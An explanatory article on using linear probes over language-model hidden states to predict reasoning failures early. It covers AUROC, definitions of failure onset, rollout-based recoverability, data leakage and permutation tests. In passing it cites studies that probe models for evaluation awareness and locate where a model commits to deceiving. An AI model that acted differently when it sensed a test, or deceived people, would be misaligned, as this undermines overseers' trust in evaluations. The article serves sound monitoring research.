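# Do linear probes reveal a language model's reasoning failures before its behaviour does, and how should a probe's accuracy be validated?

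## What a linear probe is and what an early reading would mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers now often use probes to predict whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a wrong answer. Several papers report that the prediction works after only a few tokens of reasoning, long before the answer appears. If so, a monitor that needs little computation could stop a failing attempt early or hand it to a person. But the probe might instead be detecting something simpler, such as how hard the problem is.

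### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, weighted by the scores. It then adds that token permanently to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example of how generating text one word at a time can lead a model into a false statement. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a plausible continuation, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet. But "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is one of the two largest. At the word "smallest", the text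 did not yet contain an error, but one had already become hard to avoid. The dispute over early warning is roughly about whether something inside the model registers this kind of problem before a reader could see it.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce scores for the next token. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, revises it using the tokens that came before, and passes the result to the next layer. The list that one layer produces for one token is a *hidden state*, also called an activation. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied had 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of about 131,000 numbers per token. The scores for the next token come from the last layer alone. *What do your logits know?* (2026) sums up earlier probing research as showing that hidden states contain information beyond what the next-token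 predictions contain, and this extra information makes them worth probing.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because they are prompted to or because their training encourages it. This text is called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The model generates it by the same mechanism as any other text, as David (2025) points out in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open models on 25 tasks with and without these steps. With them, average accuracy rose from 46 to 69 per cent for one model and from 52 to 77 per cent for the other, while the average output grew from about one token to 197 and 245. A trace that long can easily go wrong partway through. A researcher can cut it off at any token and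 look at the hidden state there. The text up to the cut is called a *prefix*.

### The probe

A probe takes one hidden state, h, and returns a probability that the attempt will fail:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had just three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced the weights (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, so the probe's estimate of the chance of failure is about 65 per cent. The calculation is the same for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, but the sum is longer.

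The weights come from labelled examples. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had a model work through 100 competition mathematics problems and labelled each trace 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then used ordinary logistic regression to fit w and b so that p was high for wrong traces and low for right ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures only how far along it a state lies.

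A larger classifier could detect more than a linear probe, but it might do so by solving the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if a model is computing 17 × 24 and its hidden state records only the two numbers and the model's first partial result, a strong classifier could do the multiplication itself and spot a mistake in that result. Its success would then reflect the classifier's ability to multiply and reveal nothing about the model.

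Hewitt and Liang measured the effect on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and then on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have encoded these random labels, so a probe can only score well on them by memorising. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8, so nearly all of its extra capacity had gone into memorising. The linear probe also memorised a lot, even though linear probes are supposed to be simple.

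Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear probes for a more practical reason. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The probe's score therefore depends on the hidden states and little on luck in training.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method and its problems, Belinkov (2021) reports an argument against simple probes, which is that one should use the most complex probe available to estimate how much information a hidden state holds. The argument has some merit, because a linear probe can miss information that no single direction captures. For predicting failures, the disadvantage of a linear probe seems small so far, since Yuan and colleagues found that one did as well as a small neural network on the same hidden states.

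### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Accuracy, the share of responses a probe classifies correctly, is a poor measure when failures are rare. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that collapse into endless repetition, which happened in only a few per cent of cases. They note that a monitor that never raises an alarm is then highly accurate. With 30 failures in 1,000 responses, it would be right 97 per cent of the time without detecting any of the failures.

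Most of the literature therefore reports AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple: it is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Take five attempts:

| Attempt | Outcome | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.6 |
| C | failed | 0.4 |
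| D | succeeded | 0.3 |
| E | succeeded | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two failures with each of the three successes gives six pairs. Attempt A scores higher than all three successes, and attempt C scores higher than D and E but not B. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1. A probe that gives every attempt the same score gets 0.5 because ties count half, and a probe that guesses at random also gets 0.5 on average.

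Accuracy would not have shown any of this. With the alarm threshold set at 0.5, the probe in the table misses C and raises a false alarm on B, so it is right on three of the five attempts, the same score as a monitor that never raises an alarm. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced a milder version of this problem. Only 17 per cent of the hidden states in one of their models, and 28 per cent in the other, belonged to the class their probe was meant to detect, so answering "no" every time would have been 83 and 72 per cent accurate. They reported AUROC instead of accuracy.

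AUROC also has limitations. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table leaves it at 0.83, even though the scores now imply different probabilities. It also depends on which cases are paired. If both failures came from a hard problem and all three successes from an easy one, a score that tracked only difficulty would reach a perfect 1. Finally, AUROC doesn't measure when a warning comes. De Negri and colleagues illustrate this with three monitors that have the same AUROC, although their first alarms come well before the failure, just before it and after it. This is a serious limitation for claims about *early* signals, because a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a probe gives warning before a failure.

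### Early history

Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio gave these classifiers their usual name, probes, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They tested probes on image classifiers. In one, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the deepest layer they probed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model can predict if it will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school mathematics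 problems. They retrained the whole model along with the extra output, so this was not a probe of a frozen model, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the output might be learning how hard a question is in general. Azaria and Mitchell kept the model frozen and trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training, it was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time on average, with half the statements true. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that it generalised poorly to statements generated by language models. Neither the Anthropic study nor Azaria and Mitchell's tried to detect errors in a reasoning trace while the model was still writing it.

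### Decodable, early and used

The newer claim is that a probe can detect a failure in the hidden states before it appears in the text. David reports that a probe can predict the eventual outcome after about four tokens of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the signal is present from the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text. The model's stated confidence differed little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. They call this "hidden error awareness".

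Claims that a probe reveals reasoning failures early tend to conflate three statements that need different evidence: that the failure can be decoded from the model's activations, that the signal appears before the failure shows in the model's behaviour, and that the model uses the signal.

A failure is decodable if a probe separates failures from successes better than chance on attempts outside its training data. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because the model computes each hidden state from all the text so far, and the state is therefore likely to contain information about the question's topic, wording and apparent difficulty. If any of these correlates with failure, a probe can use it. A high AUROC at the fourth token may mean that the probe identifies attempts that have already gone wrong, or only that it identifies the kinds of question on which attempts usually go wrong.

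A probe's signal is early only if the probe detects the failure from a prefix whose text does not yet reveal it. Testing this requires comparing the probe with a predictor that reads only the text of the same prefix. It also requires identifying where in the trace the error first occurs. The wrong answer comes at the end, so almost any prediction precedes it, including one made after the model has already made the error by writing that 7 × 8 = 54. De Negri and colleagues distinguish between classifying a finished response, detecting a failure already under way, and warning before it begins. Only a warning leaves time to intervene before the model has produced any of the failure.

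A model uses a signal if changing that signal would change what the model goes on to write. A probe's score cannot establish this because, as Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the model's own task does not affect the score. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on a bracket-matching task. A probe recovered the number of open brackets at each step with 82 per cent accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems while writing out its full reasoning.

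The mismatch can also occur in a probe that works. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the same model, splitting the hidden state into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false output was most sensitive. That overlap is far more than chance would give, but the output mostly does not depend on the other 88 features, which the probe weights heavily. Determining whether the output depends on what a probe detects requires experiments that alter the hidden states. Yuan and colleagues ran several and concluded that their own signal was "diagnostic, not causal".

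How much it matters whether the model uses the signal a probe detects depends on what the probe is for. A monitor that halts bad attempts needs an early signal, but it can work even if the model doesn't use that signal. Repairing the reasoning by editing the hidden state requires a signal that the model uses, and arguably so does claiming that the model "knows" it is failing.

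## Deciding what counts as the failure, when it begins, and what the probe must beat

Before anyone can say that a probe reveals a reasoning failure "earlier", they have to choose what counts as the failure, where in the trace it begins, and which other way of spotting it the probe must beat. If two teams ran the same probe on the same traces but made different choices, one could report a long warning and the other none. Here, "earlier" means at an earlier token or step as the model generates the trace. The word can also mean at a lower layer of the network, closer to the input, or at an earlier point in the model's training.

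### What can count as the failure

The simplest definition of failure is a wrong final answer. If a problem has a known solution, a program can label every attempt as right or wrong, and this is the standard label for training probes. But the label applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show when the failure began. It can also miss flawed reasoning, because some traces contain a flawed step and still end with the right answer.

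Another candidate is the first locally invalid step, meaning the first that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a small reasoning model's attempts at competition problems into segments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgements. Zhu and colleagues marked an onset wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

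Where a failure begins depends on what the judge looks for. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, used algebra software to check every equation that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, wrote while solving school mathematics problems. In 67.1 per cent of the failed attempts, every equation was true. One problem concerned a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she makes 18 dollars. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the remaining 41 to reach 82 dollars. Software that looks for false equations would find no error, because the arithmetic is correct, but a person comparing the trace with the question would object to the first multiplication.

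Researchers can also plant the error themselves, so that they know exactly where it is. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next, and replaced one earlier answer with a false value, for example one that was off by one or ten times too large. But the model did not produce the false value, which is already in the text when the probe reads it. A model can also recover from a false value. Goel and colleagues' probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer.

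Some failures are easier to see in the text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models often repeat the same text endlessly, especially when tokens are chosen with little or no randomness. De Negri and colleagues define the onset of such a failure as the first token of the first loop. Even this onset is hard to locate. They had a language model mark the loops and then checked its work by hand. They confirmed 97 to 99 per cent of the responses it had marked as degenerate, but kept its onset in only 74 to 92 per cent of the confirmed cases.

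Giving up too soon is a subtler failure. *ARBOR* (2026) represents a trace as a tree of hypotheses and records a failure when the model leaves a branch from which a solution is still reachable. Leaving a dead branch is justified. The last candidate also depends on what could still have happened, and is the step at which the model can no longer recover.

### The unrecoverable step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measure recoverability with rollouts. They cut a trace after step t and have the model continue from there several times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the prefix's value, V(t). Step 0 is the problem with no reasoning.

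The *best reachable value*, written B(t) here, is the highest value at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

B(t) = max(V(t), V(t+1), …, V(T))

T is the last step of reasoning. The *unrecoverable step*, which Subhnil and colleagues call the PIT step, is the first step at which B(t) is 0.1 or lower. They used at most 16 rollouts per prefix. One success in 16 is about 0.06, which is too low for the prefix to count as recoverable.

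An invented example shows how this works. A rectangular field has a perimeter of 60 metres and is twice as long as it is wide. What is its area? The sides are 10 and 20 metres, so the answer is 200 square metres. Suppose a model gets it wrong, and researchers run ten rollouts from each prefix of its trace:

| Step | What the model writes | V(t) | B(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.9 |
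| 1 | Calls the width w and the length 2w | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Gives the perimeter as w + 2w = 3w | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Solves 3w = 60 and gets w = 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Decides to check the sides against the perimeter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Adds 20 + 40 = 60 and accepts the result | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Multiplies 20 × 40 = 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Answers 800 square metres | – | – |

The model makes its mistake at step 2, where it counts two sides of the field instead of four. In four of the ten rollouts from there, it still notices the mistake. From step 3, it does so in only one. The model then decides to check its work, and it finds the error in half the rollouts from that point. In the actual trace, it repeats the mistake while checking, and no rollout recovers after that. B(t) stays at 0.5 through step 4 and falls to 0 at step 5, so step 5 is the unrecoverable step.

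Taking the maximum over later steps prevents a temporary dip from counting as the end. A simpler rule, which picks the first step with the lowest value, can stop too early because estimates of zero are common with few rollouts and a later prefix may still do better. Subhnil and colleagues found that the two rules gave the same step in only 15 per cent of partway failures for one model and 12.5 per cent for the other.

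A drawback of using the maximum is that the onset then depends on what the model writes later. Someone who has read only as far as step 3 may be unable to tell whether the model is about to check its work. Researchers can label the unrecoverable step once the trace is complete, but the prefix may not determine it.

### Three types of failure

The definition sorts wrong traces into three types, according to where the last prefix with a value above 0.1 lies.

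- If there is no such prefix, the trace is a *capability gap*. The field problem would be one if every value in the table, including the one at step 0, were 0 or 0.1.
- If the last such prefix comes before the end of the reasoning, the trace is a *failure partway*, and the next step is the unrecoverable one. The trace in the table is of this type: step 4 is the last prefix above 0.1, so recovery is lost at step 5.
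- If the complete reasoning still has a value above 0.1, the trace is a *near miss*. This would apply if the values at steps 5 and 6 were 0.3 and 0.2 and the model had answered 800 anyway.

Each type suggests a different response. After a near miss, sampling again may be enough. After a failure partway, going back to a point before the unrecoverable step makes more sense. A capability gap may need a stronger model, and no alarm during the attempt, however early, can save it. Subhnil and colleagues studied two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. In the smaller model, capability gaps made up 55.5 per cent of wrong traces, failures partway about 39 per cent and near misses about 5 per cent. In the larger model, the shares were 53.2 per cent, about 38 per cent and about 9 per cent.

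These labels are estimates, and too few rollouts can make them wrong. If one continuation in four succeeds from some prefix, eight independent rollouts will still all fail about 10 per cent of the time. When this happens at the last recoverable prefix, the label places the unrecoverable step too early. Of the 815 traces that Subhnil and colleagues classed as failing partway through, 84 moved to a different type when they used twice as many rollouts per prefix, mostly to capability gaps.

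The token limit for each rollout matters too. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models fresh attempts at problems under different token limits. Among problems that were not solvable almost at once, Ministral-3 solved 0 per cent with 1,024 tokens and 79 per cent with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10 to 12 per cent. So, at least for some models, an apparent lack of ability can be the result of a low token limit. Subhnil and colleagues capped each rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original attempts could run to about 16,000. A rollout from step 0 therefore had to fit a whole solution into about a quarter of the original limit, so some of their capability gaps may be problems that the model could have solved with more tokens.

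The value also need not collapse at a single step. Bulut took 148 prefixes whose first four continuations had mixed results and sampled four more from each. For 55 of the prefixes, between three and five of the eight continuations succeeded. Subhnil and colleagues found that the best reachable value was usually already low just before the unrecoverable step. The label can therefore mark a small final drop, say from 0.2 to 0.1, in a trace whose value had been low for some time.

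### One alarm, several lead times

Suppose a probe reading the field problem raises an alarm at step 3. Its lead time depends on which event the alarm is supposed to precede:

| Event that counts as the onset | Where it falls | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First false equation | Never | No lead time exists |
| First invalid step | Step 2 | 1 step late |
| Unrecoverable step | Step 5 | 2 steps early |
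| Wrong answer written | Step 7 | 4 steps early |

The table includes the first row because every equation in the trace is true, as in the egg problem. Across the other rows, the probe and its score stay the same, but the result changes from a late detection to a warning well in advance.

Researchers who define the failure differently report very different onsets. Zhu and colleagues found over 85 per cent of the onsets they identified in the first 30 per cent of the trace. Subhnil and colleagues found that the median unrecoverable step came 70 per cent of the way through for the smaller model and 75 per cent for the larger. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) resampled continuations to find the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving, and often found it around the final third of the trace. Models and tasks also differ between these papers, so the definitions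 may explain only part of the gap.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because it scores one set of predictions against two definitions of when failure begins. GPT-5.5 read the full records of failed attempts by web-browsing agents and named the first step that had gone wrong. Two people then marked the point of failure in 200 of these attempts. When they placed it at the step where too few actions remained to finish the task, GPT-5.5 never named a later step. When they placed it at the start of a loop that the agent never left, GPT-5.5 named a later step in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

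A model can lose the chance to recover before it makes an invalid step, whereas in the field problem the invalid step comes first. Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before each error. In a little over 20 per cent of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, none did. Some of those problems were probably too hard for the model from the start. An alarm in those traces could come before the first invalid step and still be too late to help.

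### What "before behaviour" can mean

Even after the failure and its onset are defined, there are three ways to interpret the claim that a probe detects the failure before the model's behaviour shows it. They differ in how much the claim, if true, would establish about the hidden states.

The weakest claim is that the signal comes before the model writes its answer. Supporting it only requires a probe that predicts the outcome from a prefix ending before the answer. Yuan and colleagues did this with an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step alone, 98 per cent of what they got from the full trace. But a probe can pass this test by detecting that the question is hard, or that the reasoning written so far already contains a mistake. Researchers can also cut a trace short and prompt the model to answer at once, as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning Theater*. On an exam that mostly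 tests recall, both this forced answer and a probe predicted the model's final choice long before another language model could do so from the reasoning text. Forcing an answer needs no access to hidden states, so it is a natural baseline for any probe meant to predict the outcome early.

A stronger meaning is that the signal comes before the faulty token. Testing this requires a label for where each failure begins and an alarm threshold that researchers fix before seeing the results. De Negri and colleagues test probes for loops in this way. An alarm before the onset cannot be a reaction to the failure itself, but the earlier text may already have revealed the problem, as "Pluto is the smallest" does in Azaria and Mitchell's example.

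The strongest claim is that the signal comes before a competent reader of the text could detect the failure. To support it, the probe must outperform a reader who makes the same prediction from the same question and prefix, without seeing the rest of the trace. The reader could be a person, a capable language model or a trained text classifier. Hiding the rest of the trace matters because, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, a mistaken step can look reasonable given everything before it and become suspicious only when the next step fails to follow. A reader with the whole trace can therefore find the source of an error that a reader stopped at that step may have no grounds to question.

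"Could tell" must also be defined relative to a particular reader, because a model computes its hidden states from the text, and a reader who could run the model in their head would know everything that a probe can find. Beating a poor reader shows little. Yuan and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier based on word frequencies, which cannot follow an argument or check a sum. A reader who looked for signs of hesitation would not do much better. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about equally common before and after the point where a model stops revising its answer.

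A probe that beats a competent reader does not necessarily raise its alarm before the error. With a mistake of the kind that Wang and colleagues describe, a probe could respond to the faulty step after the model has written it and still be ahead of anyone reading the prefix. That would be too late for a monitor meant to prevent the error. To show that hidden states register a coming failure before there is anything to see, a study therefore needs evidence that the probe both beats the reader and raises its alarm before the error.

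## Training the probe and checking it against chance

Most studies train their probes in much the same way. Researchers generate reasoning traces, grade the answers, record hidden states at chosen tokens and layers, standardise them and fit a regularised logistic regression. They then pick a layer and score the probe on problems it did not train on. Several possible mistakes in this process raise the score, so they are easy to miss.

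### Collecting traces and hidden states

The first step is to sample traces, usually several per problem. Subhnil and colleagues sampled at least four attempts at each of 35,854 problems, which gave them 144,000 traces per model. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. When these graders err, they tend to reject a correct answer because of its format. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) checked 200 automatic grades by hand and agreed with 195. In the other five, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of how the model wrote it. Subhnil and colleagues found that their grader rejected "true" where the reference answer was "yes". Correcting such labels changed their probe's AUROC by at most 0.004, but such errors are systematic. If a grader often marks correct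 answers to yes-or-no questions as wrong, a probe can raise its score by recognising those questions.

The next choice is which token's hidden state to train the probe on. A hidden state depends on all the text up to its token, so a probe trained on states recorded after the answer checks a finished answer instead of predicting whether the model will fail. Ghosh and colleagues meant to read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but an early version of their code kept recording during generation and stored states from the model's output. They fixed the bug and added an automatic test for it.

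Subhnil and colleagues had a bug in the opposite direction. Their code padded shorter traces to a common length without adjusting the positions, so it read each step up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Reading too early can't leak the answer, but it makes any claim about which step a signal belongs to less precise.

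Trace length can also leak to the probe in a subtler way, through the position it reads. Some positions, such as the halfway point, can only be found once the trace is complete. A probe that reads the halfway point may pick up how far into the text it is, and therefore how long the whole trace will be. Trace length helps to predict failure, but a live monitor would not have it.

### Splitting the data by problem

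Before training the probe, researchers set aside some of the data to test it. They should split the data by problem, so that all attempts at one problem are in the same set. If they split by trace, the same problem can appear in both sets, and the probe can predict the outcome of a test attempt from the outcomes of training attempts at that problem.

Subhnil and colleagues split their data both by problem and by trace. When they split by trace, 97.6 per cent of the held-out traces shared a problem with a training trace. This leak barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the larger. They also measured how much more often their probe missed partway failures than near misses, after adjusting for trace length, difficulty and other variables. For the smaller model, this gap was 3.7 percentage points when they split by problem and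 8.5 when they split by trace. They had decided in advance to count only a gap above 8 points, so the gap would have counted as a finding only under the leaky split. The leak may do more damage in a study with few problems and many attempts at each, because the probe has less to memorise.

The same rule applies to other near-duplicates. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers to 500 medical exam questions. They used each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and kept both versions on the same side of the split.

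### Fitting the weights

Researchers standardise the hidden states by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training data only. This puts all the entries on the same scale. Without it, layers are hard to compare. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations in a small open model grew about eightfold in size from the early layers to the late ones.

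Scale matters because of how the fitting works. Regularised logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The first term rewards the probe for giving high probabilities to what happened. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. An entry with small values needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so the same λ constrains a probe more at a layer where the activations are small.

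Some researchers penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. This sets most weights to exactly zero, but the neurons with nonzero weights are not necessarily where the model stores the information. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected this way correlated strongly with neurons that the method had dropped. The method might have kept those instead if the training data had been slightly different.

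### Choosing the layer

A model has dozens of layers, and researchers usually train a probe on many of them and report the best. If they pick the best layer by its score on the test data, that score is too high. With m failures and n successes in the test set, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 100 of each, this is about 0.04. Suppose someone trains useless probes on 16 layers and reports the highest score. If the 16 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

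Mishra and colleagues used a test set of this size, tested probes at every second layer and picked the layer with the best test score. Their average AUROC was 0.775, far higher than this selection could produce from probes that had learned nothing, though it may have added a few hundredths. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, searched more widely. They trained probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. For each dataset, they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark and reported that same AUROC. One of these probes scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. They did not pick the best of the 80 layers for the random directions, so the comparison favours the probe, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

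The problems should be divided into three sets, one for fitting the probe, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score. Ghosh and colleagues did this, and one of their results shows why a separate final test set is needed. For a very small model on hard mathematics problems, no probe passed their checks when they tried five depths in the model. When they tried 21, one passed with an AUROC of 0.708, but it scored only 0.33 on the final test set. They had only 16 cases for choosing and 12 for testing, and they advise treating the result as noise.

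It also helps to choose the layer by a quantity other than the one under study. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 by how well a probe predicted the final answer. They used no information about the type of failure or the unrecoverable step, so the choice could not favour their later results on either.

### Shuffling the labels

Even with these precautions, a probe's score needs a baseline, because a probe has so many weights. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B responded to 100 mildly questionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. In 42 cases, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Predicting this behaviour poses the same statistical problem as predicting a reasoning failure, although asking a question is not itself a failure. The probe had to predict whether the model would ask or answer from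 the 8,192 entries of the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

A probe fits the training data perfectly if its weights give each of the 100 examples a total with the right sign. This places 100 conditions on 8,192 adjustable weights. Unless some of the hidden states are linear combinations of others, there are weights that meet all 100 conditions for any set of labels, including labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain information about the labels.

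Jalal-Kamali scored the probe only on examples outside its training data, using nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the 100 examples into five groups of 20 with about the same mix of outcomes, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 80 again, and use these inner splits to choose the strength of the penalty, λ.
3. Fit the probe on the 80 with that λ and score it on the 20.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside in turn.

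Each probe's λ is chosen without using the examples that the probe is scored on. Jalal-Kamali then ran a permutation test to measure how well this procedure scores by chance, shuffling the labels among the 100 examples and repeating the whole procedure, and doing this 200 times for each layer. If k of the N shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

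The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. The probe scored 0.63 at the first layer, 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 on. From layer 16 on, it scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs.

Each of these tests covers a single layer, so none accounts for choosing the best one. That matters little here because so many layers score about the same. When a probe beats chance by less, every shuffled run should include the choice of layer. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, does this by taking the highest score across layers within each shuffle. The effect can be sizeable. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), on machine learning with repeated measurements of the same people, repeated its model selection inside each shuffle. This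 raised the average score on shuffled labels by 0.044 and the threshold that only 5 per cent of shuffled runs exceeded from 0.676 to 0.715, so a probe scoring 0.70 would no longer have passed.

A permutation test rules out luck and memorised training examples, but it does not show which information in the hidden states a probe uses. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in those states, including the topic, length and wording of the question. A probe that relied entirely on question length would therefore also beat the shuffled runs, as long as length was related to the outcome. Mishra and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.488 on shuffled labels, but this is not enough to establish their conclusion that the real signal was "correctness-driven rather than spurious activation structure". *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*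 (2026), which applies the same kind of test to models of brain recordings, states that the test does not rule out every form of leakage or confounding.

In Jalal-Kamali's study, the ambiguity of the requests was such a correlate. Some requests were more ambiguous than others, and the hidden states of a model with only 1 billion parameters reflected this. An identical probe on that model predicted the responses with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, even though the model had not written any of them. The large model's probe did about 14 points better, and only this margin might reflect the large model's own behaviour. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that some of the margin could also come from a more detailed representation of the same prompt.

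When each problem has several attempts, researchers can also shuffle the labels only among attempts at the same problem. Each problem then keeps its success rate, so a probe can't beat the shuffled runs just by detecting which problems are hard. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) similarly shuffled labels within each group of examples built from the same scenario.

### Control tasks and selectivity

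Hewitt and Liang's control task gave each distinct word a random label to test for a kind of memorising that a permutation test misses. Each word keeps its label in both the training and the test data, so a probe that memorises words also does well on new sentences. In a permutation test, memorising the shuffled labels doesn't help on the test data. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the small neural network.

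Selectivity can change which layer looks best. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, so the probe can rely more on each word's usual part of speech.

For reasoning traces, a researcher could assign random labels to problems instead of words, give every attempt at a problem that problem's label, and run the usual procedure. If the data are properly split by problem, the probe should score close to chance. A clearly higher score would mean that attempts at the same problem had ended up in both the training and test sets. An ordinary permutation test can miss this leak, because shuffling the labels of individual traces also removes any tendency for attempts at the same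 problem to share a label. The control would still miss paraphrased duplicates of a problem, since each version would get its own random label.

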